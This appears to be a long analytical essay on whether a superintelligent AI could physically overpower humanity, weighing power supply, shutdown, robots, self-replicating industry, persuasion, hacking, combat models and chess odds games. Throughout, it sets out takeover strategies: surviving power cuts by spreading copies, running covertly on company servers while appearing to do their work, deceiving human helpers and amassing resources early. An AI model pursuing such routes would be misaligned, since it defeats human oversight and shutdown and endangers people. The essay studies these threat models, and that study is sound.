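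AI data centres already face obstacles to expansion. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) identifies power grids as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, more than the national peak demand of 45 gigawatts, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Gas turbines are scarce after orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and critical inputs for power electronics come from a few producers, notably in China. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. Developers also need investors to keep lending, and they face growing opposition to new sites from communities.

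A superintelligence could probably shorten some of these delays, since permits and connection queues are human procedures and better software can get more out of existing power lines. But turbines and transformers would still have to be manufactured, so annual doubling would require factories to multiply almost as fast, perhaps with robots building robots. None of these rates is a forecast of when humans would lose control, because an AI could also take over energy that people already produce.

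### Could people just cut the power?

A computer stops as soon as it loses power, while people can live through a blackout for days. AI data centres are also easy to find, since the IEA tracks them by satellite. Morales reports that 93 large ones have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of more than half a gigawatt each. Backup batteries and diesel generators would only delay a shutdown, unless someone kept delivering fuel. People could also stop the machines by turning off their cooling, because a refrigerator-sized rack of AI servers will soon give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Attackers in conflict zones have already targeted data centres.

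This objection is strong if the AI needs a few enormous sites, but weaker if it can run almost anywhere. If people shut off 99 percent of the power to the world's data centres, about 550 megawatts would remain, enough for 55,000 copies of the AI at 10 kilowatts each. More efficient chips would make the AI even harder to shut down, since a copy that needed only 20 watts could run on a solar panel and a battery.

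Political divisions make a complete shutdown harder still. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85 percent of data-centre electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Each would have to trust its rivals to switch off their machines too. A government that thought its own AI was safe, or that feared losing a war without it, might refuse.

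People also depend on the grids that power the computers. If they know where the AI is running, they can disconnect only those buildings and leave the hospitals on. If they don't, they may have to black out whole regions, which would also stop water pumps, refrigerators and payments. A long blackout kills people, but an AI whose files survive on a disk can start again when the power returns. To prevent that, people would have to find and erase the files, or keep suitable computers switched off indefinitely.

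An AI would also depend on people for electricity, because power stations need them to bring fuel, replace parts and repair storm damage. If it killed or alienated those people too early, it would cut off its own supply. Generators at the data centres would not remove this dependence, since their gas would still arrive through pipelines that people operate. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power may serve data centres by 2030, perhaps a seventh to a quarter of their average demand. Most developers prefer a grid connection, partly because a reliable onsite plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand.

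An AI would be much harder to cut off if it ran the grid itself. Energy companies already use AI to watch for failures in power lines and transformers, and the IEA warns that digital equipment gives attackers new ways in. But monitoring equipment does not give an AI control of it, and adoption is slow. Energy companies in an IEA survey named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Even on a highly automated grid, staff could open the breakers by hand if they still knew how, could reach them and were not misled by false reports from the control room. Even if nobody built power stations for the AI, this defence would weaken each year at utilities that stopped training people for manual work.

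Cutting the power therefore works best early, while the AI is confined to known sites and people agree that they must act. Once an AI has spread or helps run the grid, cutting the power may harm people more than it harms the AI. Whether people notice in time probably matters more than how many watts each side controls.

AI does not command more energy than humanity today, so that part of the energy premise is false. Data centres use about 0.3 percent as much energy as people do in total, and AI systems have no secure control over even that. Whether a superintelligence could gain control later is an open question. It would do so if it had a supply that people could not shut down by order, sabotage or force, and could also cut or take over enough of theirs. Its own supply might be far smaller than 20 terawatts, but robots or people willing to work for the AI would have to fuel, guard and repair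 it.

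## Material: machines, factories and hired hands

An AI would need robots or willing people to do anything outside a computer, including running its own power supply. In a 2023 essay in Palladium, Wolf Tivy bases a case for human defeat on the possibility that AI will stop depending on people. He writes that today's software is no rival to humanity because it would collapse if human society did. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, might run mines and factories with robots that made all their own parts. Tivy thinks this would take only modest advances in industrial technology, since factory robots are limited mostly by their lack of intelligence.

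His argument has four steps:

1. A position of power is secure only if it rests on "a strong material advantage in decisive capabilities".
2. Humans hold their position because nothing else on Earth has organised general intelligence.
3. AGI would become better at this than people, and companies would put it in charge of industry because that would be profitable.
4. People would be left with roles such as owning, taxing and receiving benefits, which they could no longer defend.

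The AI would not need a surprise attack or any exotic invention besides AGI itself. Tivy also does not expect people to stay safe by using some AIs to guard against others. He compares this to a ruler relying on mercenaries, who eventually notice that they hold the decisive power. A fully automated industry could also let the air and water become unfit for people, since only the inside of its factories would have to stay in working order.

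Tivy's argument does not depend on secrecy or speed, so close monitoring of AI systems would not refute it. Its weakest step is the last, that people who cannot defend their property by force would lose it. Pensioners and small countries keep theirs, though they rely on police, courts and allied armies made up of people who benefit from the same rules, and robots might not benefit from them. Much of what Tivy describes is displacement rather than conflict. It matters to a conflict mainly because people who had already automated everything would start the fight without factories of their own. Tivy grants that his scenario depends on advances nobody can predict, and that governments could still stop it.

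### Winning by numbers

In a post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it, if they wanted to and worked together. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

His estimate of their number starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training would then be enough for

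10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years of work. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

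The world's computing stock has almost reached these figures and may have passed them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures the stock in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the H100 at 15,800, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies.

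| Computing stock | H100 equivalents | Copies at 10¹⁴ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| All AI chips running, end of 2025 | 16 million | 160 million |
| The same, if the stock triples in 2026 | 48 million | 480 million |

The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last row assumes the stock grows as fast in 2026 as in 2025. This is plausible, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

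Chips do not reach these rated speeds in practice, and the assumption about what one copy needs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a copy needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, all the chips running at the end of 2025 would have supported only 16 million copies.

Counting words gives a separate check. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens, or pieces of words, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce with a leading open model. These chips make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second in answer to short requests, but only 500 million if each request came with 128,000 tokens of background. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 570 million copies with short requests, or 14 million with long ones. The lower figure is probably closer for an AI on a long assignment, which has to keep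 track of a lot of background. Each copy would still write about ten times as fast as a person speaks, and would work without breaks.

Karnofsky's numbers look about right for the hardware, but today's AI copies cannot yet do the work he has in mind. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

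A large population of AI copies would run on computers that other people own. Five companies owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world total since 2022 has gone to the United States. Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or switch off the places where most of the servers are, so he thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and build machines. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might use a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work. Once the headquarters was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

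He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because any chips left idle or used for something else would be available to the first AI that broke into them or found someone to rent them. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the AIs work together. If half of them stayed loyal to their owners, humanity would have gained as many workers as its enemy. He replies to the idea of a balance of power by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs against those of humans, but this is right only if the AIs form one side.

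### What an AI would lack

The copies would start without bodies. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*, the world had about 4.66 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, or about one for every thousand people of working age. Most are arms bolted to a factory floor that repeat a few movements, depend on people for setup and repair, and could not dig a trench or replace a transformer.

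Computers also need physical maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software could often restart the work, but somebody had to replace the broken parts. AI chips generally last for several years, so an AI with power, cooling and a repair crew could keep running for a good while without new ones.

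Making new chips would be far harder. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, whose factories are mainly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* names two further chokepoints: three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An AI that seized a chip factory would soon run out of supplies unless it also controlled or could buy from the firms that provide gases, lenses and spare parts.

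An AI would also lack mines, land and the legal right to own anything. At first, it would have to get nearly everything physical through people, whether or not they knew who they were working for.

### Money, people and computers

Money is the simplest means of conversion, because people already build and deliver things for customers they know nothing about. AI models earn a lot of it for the companies that own them. Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $45 billion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is less than 2 percent of world military spending in 2024, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about $2.7 trillion. The money also belongs to Anthropic, and the models have no power to spend it.

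There is much less evidence of AIs earning money by themselves. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts, and people had to stock the shelves. With newer models, the shop was mostly profitable by the end of the year. An AI could earn far more by selling software or trading, but the experiment covered, on a tiny scale, every step from making decisions to earning money to hiring people.

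Money is most useful to an AI before anyone knows there is a conflict. After that, banks can freeze its accounts, and suppliers can refuse its orders or face arrest for filling them. An AI would do better to buy machines and supplies early, but investigators could trace those purchases.

A superintelligence could persuade people to help it whom it could not hire. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes three experiments that measured the effect of persuasion on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. A control group had no discussion. The statements covered 707 political issues.

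The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points compared with the control group, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent and better instructions by up to 27 percent, while tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

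These are large effects for a conversation of a few minutes. But changing your mind about a tax in a survey carries no risk, while helping a machine that your government is hunting could put you in prison. On the other hand, the averages may understate what an AI could do, since it would need only the people most willing to help. If one person in 10,000 agreed to do something risky, an AI that approached ten million people would have a thousand helpers, though several of the people it approached would probably have reported it to the police.

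An AI that deceives its helpers does not need to persuade them to support it, because they can believe they are working for someone else. People are bad at spotting some kinds of fakes. In a test described in *Data Insights*, American adults correctly identified AI-generated images from recent models only 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. In October 2026, during an outside evaluation of AI systems, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but they did not get any private data.

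Breaking into computers could give an AI money, secrets, chips to run on and control of connected machines. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, which created extra work for the attackers.

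The cost of such work has fallen since then. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The browser's makers had already fixed the flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models at this kind of work. An AI that planned to break into computers would therefore face many human criminals and defenders with tools not much worse than the best on sale.

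So far, harm to the public has not risen in line with AI systems' ability in tests. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is only weak evidence of safety, because polls of individuals would miss a quiet theft from a company, and a careful intruder would try not to be noticed. But it does suggest that ability in tests turns into damage more slowly than one would expect from the tests alone.

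Hacking a factory also gives less control than owning it. A hacker can stop the robots or make them produce faulty parts, but a person on the factory floor can still unplug them. Hacking is therefore better suited to disabling the other side's machines than to taking them over, because an AI would need guards to keep them.

### New technology

Inventions might let a side with few machines defeat one with many, and AI has begun to speed up some physical research. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, working with an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of one method of making proteins by 40 percent. The model designed tens of thousands of experiments and robots ran most of them, but people still handled the chemicals and had built and paid for the laboratory.

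Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance less by 2030 than the digital parts. Drug trials, for example, take so long that any drug that gets through them by 2030 is already in development. Some of this delay protects patients, and an AI at war could skip it. *AI in 2030* adds that cheap digital research would give people a strong reason to remove the physical delays, so an AI might not have to build the faster laboratories itself.

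### Factories that build factories

A few robots could become a great many if they could make more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants to support them. The *doubling time* is how long such an industrial base takes to double in size. If it begins with *N*₀ machines and doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

The doubling time depends on how much equipment the base makes each year, minus what wears out, relative to its own size. Suppose a group of robots, mines and factories weighs a million tonnes. If it makes 500,000 tonnes of its own kinds of equipment a year and 100,000 tonnes wear out, it grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years. If it makes only 150,000 tonnes, it grows by 5 percent a year and doubles in about fourteen years. Better designs, longer working hours and less idle machinery would raise output.

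Even one missing part can stop this growth. Suppose the base makes everything except the chips that control its robots, and has enough chips in store for a million robots. It can build only a million more, however fast it has been growing. Engineers use the term *closure* for the share of its own needs that a system can make. Making simple, heavy parts such as frames quickly raises closure measured by weight, but the machines cannot work without chips, sensors and precision bearings, which are much harder to make.

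In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimate how fast such growth might be. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises perhaps tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers. With present physical technology and unlimited AI planning, they think robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year, and faster as designs improved. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which molecular-scale machines might reproduce in days or weeks. They stress that the true speeds could be higher or lower.

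How soon robots could match the human workforce depends heavily on how fast their number doubles. In 2024 the stock of industrial robots grew by about 9 percent, a rate that doubles it every eight years. Growing from 4.66 million robots to five billion, or one for every person of working age, would take about ten doublings (log₂ 1,073). Most present robots are too specialised to build a factory, so the table also includes a starting stock of an assumed 100,000 robots that could do general physical work.

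| Doubling time | From 4.66 million robots | From 100,000 general robots |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years (the 2024 rate) | 81 years | 125 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 31 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 16 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 16 months |

The second starting point is 47 times smaller than the first, but growing from it takes fewer than six extra doublings. An AI with a small but truly self-reproducing industrial base might therefore overtake an opponent with a much larger but slow-growing industry, if the opponent left it alone for long enough.

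Raw materials would not be the main limit at this scale. Five billion 70-kilogram robots would weigh 350 million tonnes, and the world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. The mines, factories and power plants needed to build and power the robots would weigh much more and would have to grow just as fast.

With a one-year doubling time, people would have years to see the growth coming. The stock of robots would be about 37 million after three years and 150 million after five, and it would add 2.5 billion in the final year. But people might not want to stop it, since for most of that time the robots would be making cheap goods for their owners. If people did decide to stop it, large factories would be far easier to bomb than files on a server.

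I know of no industry that has yet reproduced itself without people, so the one-year estimate is a calculation about something nobody has seen.

 Davidson and Hadshar's first stage is better grounded, because it needs only human workers who follow an AI's instructions.

### Machines the size of molecules

An AI that could build things molecule by molecule might not need mines, chip factories or millions of workers. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this kind of manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would press reactive molecules together at chosen points to build diamond-like structures with every atom in its planned place. Drexler calculated that a system of such machines could assemble a one-kilogram object within hours. If the system could also build copies of itself, the number of systems would double within hours.

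The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for work on carbon molecules, objected that the tools would be too thick to fit around a single reaction and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed picking up atoms one at a time with fingers, and he pointed to ribosomes, the machines in cells that build proteins by bringing the right molecules together. Both had a point, because ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build other molecular machines, but they work in water with soft, folded chains, while Drexler wanted dry, rigid structures that no living thing makes.

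The blogger titotal, a physicist who works with computer simulations, reported in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) that only a few researchers had ever worked on building diamond-like structures this way, and that their output had dwindled since the early 2010s. Experimenters had moved single atoms on surfaces but were still very far from building a factory. titotal also doubts that a superintelligence could work out the rest by thought alone. Simulations of atoms rely on approximations, so someone has to check them in a laboratory, and a small error in one of a tool's thousands of parts could ruin it.

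Slow progress by a handful of people with little money is weak evidence of what a superintelligence with a large laboratory could do. It is still evidence against the idea that the design is nearly ready and needs only someone clever enough to understand it. The need for experiments matters more, because an AI would have to obtain a laboratory and run it for some time before it had any of the advantages of nanotechnology. Proteins and cells look like an easier start, since they already work and many companies will make them to order, but they are much weaker than diamond.

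titotal's review does not touch Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from algae, which concerns only what physics allows. Neither Tivy nor Karnofsky relies on molecular factories. If such factories turn out to be impractical, an AI would have to win with ordinary machines, and would depend on people for longer.

### Millions of cooperating people

No single person or company runs the supply chains that produce ordinary machines. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines each have more than 100,000 parts, and the company buys from about 5,000 suppliers, which have their own suppliers. The full chain includes miners, lorry drivers, electricians and the people who cook for them. A common objection to takeover stories is that an AI would need these people and could not force them all to work. Terror would work poorly in a chip factory, where one careless worker can spoil a batch.

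But very few of these people have to agree with the final customer, or even know who it is. A miner sells copper to a trader, and the copper may end up in a tank or a kitchen appliance. An AI could use the same supply chain if it could pay and nobody had identified it as an enemy. The objection applies mainly to an AI that fights openly while it still needs that supply chain.

Tivy's reply goes further. He expects people themselves to remove the need for human workers. Each company saves money by automating jobs, and none has to intend the overall result. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. One in five American workers now gives AI some tasks that other people would otherwise have done.

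Physical work has changed much less. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and the yearly number has hardly changed since 2021. Companies have had a profit motive to automate factories for decades, so that motive alone does not guarantee fast automation. Tivy would say that automation was slow because it lacked intelligence, which AI is now making cheap. If he is right, yearly robot installations should start to rise steeply.

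An AI would have to replace only the parts of the human economy that keep its chips, power and machines going. It could do without restaurants, schools and most farms. With a few years' supply of chips, it could also put off chipmaking, the hardest part to replace. It would still need general robots that could repair one another, and companies do not yet sell any that can. Until they do, the workers that the AI's machines still depend on can stop them by staying at home, if they know there is a reason to and enough of them agree.

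## How much skill makes up for missing material

An AI would probably begin a conflict with far less energy and far fewer machines than humanity. To win, it would have to make up for the missing material with better thinking. Combat mathematics gives one estimate of how much better. Handicap games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, give another. Chess programs have played more than a million of these games since 2024.

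### Lanchester's combat equations

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote down equations for how two armies wear each other down. Suppose the sides have *A* and *B* units left. Each unit on side A destroys *α* enemy units a day, and each unit on side B destroys *β*. If every unit can aim at any enemy, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

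d*A*/d*t* = −*βB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*

Multiply the top equation by *αA* and the bottom one by *βB*, and both right-hand sides become −*αβAB*. So *αA*² and *βB*² always fall at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes:

*αA*² − *βB*² = constant

This is the *square law*. The side that starts with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins, because the other side's product reaches zero first. Numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that if the products are equal, both armies dwindle to nothing. To win, an army that faces twice its own number must therefore be more than four times as effective as its enemy.

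The result changes if units fire blindly into an area, since they then hit more often when the area holds more targets. Each side's losses now depend on both armies' numbers:

d*A*/d*t* = −*βAB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*αAB*

The same method gives *αA* − *βB* = constant, which is the *linear law*. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies it to modern indirect fire and to ancient combat with hand weapons, where most of a large army has to wait its turn to fight. Under the square law, a small increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting skill, but *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that this is not true under the linear law.

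Suppose 100 robots fight 10,000 soldiers. For the robots to force a draw, each must be 10,000 times as effective as a soldier under the square law, but only 100 times as effective under the linear law. If each robot is 100 times as effective, the linear law predicts that the two sides destroy each other. Under the square law, the soldiers win and lose only about 50 of their 10,000, since √(10,000² − 100 × 100²) ≈ 9,950 survive.

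Better planning could help the robots aim and let them choose whom to fight and when. Suppose they catch the soldiers in 100 separate groups of 100. If each robot is 100 times as effective as a soldier, the 100 robots start with a strength of 100 × 100², or 1,000,000, under the square law. Destroying each group uses up 100², or 10,000, so the robots have just enough strength to destroy all 100 groups one after another. Fighting all the soldiers at once would require an effectiveness of 10,000 instead of 100. An AI that could deal with governments one at a time would gain in the same way.

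Real battles fit these laws unevenly. The usual evidence for the square law is the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, which J. H. Engel analysed in 1954 using daily records of American troop strength. Stymfal (2022), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, fitted other equations to the same battle. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that in those fits the square law accounted for 99 percent of the variation, the linear law for 90 percent, and a third law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, for 94 percent. Because all three laws fit this well, the battle is weak evidence for any one of them.

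Lanchester's equations fit larger battles less well. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used detailed daily data on two Second World War battles. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical battles, says the equations failed on these data. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also found that neither the linear nor the square law fits the Ardennes. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops who fought each day at Kursk, the linear law fit best, but it accounted for 62 percent of the variation, against 29 percent for the square law. The equations may do better over short periods of continuous fighting. The Dupuy Institute (2018) describes testing this on 60 engagements, most of which lasted two or three days.

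So nobody can say whether a side outnumbered 100 to 1 would need to be 100 or 10,000 times as effective to match its opponent. The basic equations also leave out reinforcements, supplies and surrender, which could matter more than marksmanship. But they are still useful for showing that being ten times as effective may not make up for being outnumbered ten to one.

### A game that nobody could win

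In an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel imagines a chess game against a mind a hundred times smarter than any human, in which the superintelligence has only its king and pawns. Although he is not a practised player, he would expect to win by trading piece for piece until the superintelligence had nothing left. He also thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players consistently beat a superintelligence at StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies.

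Hoel describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation without dying. He compares it to a StarCraft game in which the superintelligence starts with a single worker and human bases cover the rest of the map. He argues that no strategy could win this consistently, and that complexity hurts the clever player because it makes plans less reliable and makes numbers and resources matter more.

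Hoel is clearly right about the king and pawns. The comparison with the world is weaker, since an AI might have many copies of itself, hire people and avoid open war until it had grown. The size of the handicap at which skill stops helping also matters. Hoel chose a huge handicap for chess and did not test his guess about StarCraft.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried to find out how much material an ordinary player needs. Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*. If your opponent is rated *d* points above you, your expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

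1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

titotal estimated his own rating at about 1,100 and that of the chess program Stockfish 14 at 3,549. His expected score in an ordinary game was therefore about one in 1.3 million.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. A 90 percent score normally means a lead of about 380 rating points. Adding that to the rating gap between him and Stockfish makes the queen worth roughly 2,800 points of skill for him. When Stockfish played without both bishops, he won about half the time. When it was missing only a rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before he drew one, and he needed about 30 more to get a win, a rate of about 2 percent. When it was missing only a knight, Stockfish beat him easily every time.

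He tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. By that count, he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent. If each side then lost its bishops and knights, he would lead 27 to 18, or by 50 percent. Trades also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

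The rook result shows that material matters only when it is in use. titotal did far worse with an extra rook than with two extra bishops, though by the usual count the rook is worth only one point less. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so he had to face Stockfish's opening play with roughly equal forces. By the time his extra rook could join in, he had usually lost much of his lead. Humanity's factories and armies could likewise count for little if an AI did most of its damage before anyone mobilised them.

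Material is also worth more to players who know how to use it. Larry Kaufman, a chess grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength, one level below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, because they soon give pieces away.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment because it searches for the move that does best against perfect replies. A side without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it plays, so this search gives Stockfish little basis for choosing a tricky position over a simple one.

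Suppose the weaker side can choose between a quiet move that wins 5 percent of the time against a human and a trap that wins 80 percent of the time if the human falls for it and loses otherwise. If one human in four falls for it, the trap wins 20 percent of the time, four times as often as the quiet move, but an engine that assumed a perfect opponent would never choose it.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference. If you choose at random, nobody can take advantage of you, but you gain nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Exploiting mistakes requires taking a risk, because always playing paper beats that opponent but loses if they switch to scissors.

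Volunteers have built chess bots that take this risk, using versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers retrained the program's neural network on games in which it played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. The retrained bot then played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with about fifteen minutes a side. It won 14, drew two and lost two. Until then, the best result in official matches of this kind was three wins, eight draws and ten losses, by a different program.

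Changing how the bots search ahead improved them further. A chess program searches a tree of possible moves and replies. In the usual method, the longer the search runs, the more it favors the opponent's best reply. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) keeps the opponent in the tree fallible. After a set number of visits to a position where it is the opponent's turn, the program fixes the predicted frequency of each reply. Further search can still improve the program's own moves, but it no longer corrects the opponent's mistakes.

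Joshi tested both methods by having the program play without a queen against the same opponent. The middle column shows how often the program won with the usual method, and the right-hand column how often it won with Joshi's.

| Positions examined per move | Usual method | Fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual method, giving the program 25 times as much computation made it worse, because it stopped setting traps that a perfect opponent would avoid. More computation helped only when the program had a realistic model of its opponent.

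titotal's nine wins out of ten are therefore a bad guide to what a missing queen means. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the bot that plays without its queen performed at a rating of 2,000 to 2,700 on the website Lichess, depending on how long its opponents had to think. titotal's rating there for games of medium length was 1,600. Even against the bottom of the bot's range, that gives him an expected score of only 9 percent with the same extra queen.

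### Masters with an extra rook

In November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem for slow games against the bots, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot won 18, drew eight and lost five of the 31 games it played without a rook. Its opponents' official ratings averaged 2,166, and it performed at 2,321, the level of a strong master. It moved quickly and ran on a home computer that was playing up to 12 games at once.

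The humans had to play almost perfectly to win. Lichess scores players' accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and nobody with an accuracy below 97 percent beat the bot. Some players lost with 90 to 92 percent, and few of these losses came from obvious blunders. The bot kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, then won as the opponent made a series of smaller errors.

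Even the world's best players usually lose fast games to the bot when it has the same handicap. Playing without a rook, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest fast players, lost to this bot by 9.5 to 4.5. Nakamura had already lost by 14 to 2 when the bot lacked only a knight, and he had expected the rook to make more of a difference.

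In early 2026 Leela Chess Zero's developers offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat a bot that gave up its queen in exchange for the opponent's knight. A run of strong players failed in fast games. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a winning score, 20 points to 14, and even he lost more games than he won on his first day. The bot often aimed for blocked positions in which the human could not make progress without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

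These results partly contradicted an earlier essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* It estimated that losing a queen would reduce the chess program AlphaZero from about 3,500 points to 1,500, so that a grandmaster should "reliably crush" it. The essay counted each pawn's worth of material as 200 points, but Leela Chess Zero's developers later estimated roughly 70 for their bots. The essay's prediction was still right for grandmasters with enough time to think.

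### Time to think

Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster aged about 60 and a former US champion, has played the bots with several handicaps and at more than one speed. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives Benjamin's record in games of ten minutes plus three seconds a move. The result of his slower match, at an hour plus 30 seconds a move, and the figures for one-minute games come from Kaufman's later exchange with Blass (2025). The table lists these with the other results, and its last column gives the humans' share of the points.

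| Bot plays without | Human players | Time for each human | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Fast specialists (Lichess ratings above 3,000) | 1 minute | 19% |
| Queen | Benjamin | 10 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 94% |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 25% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 29% |
| Knight | Benjamin | 10 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 10% |
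| Knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 56% |

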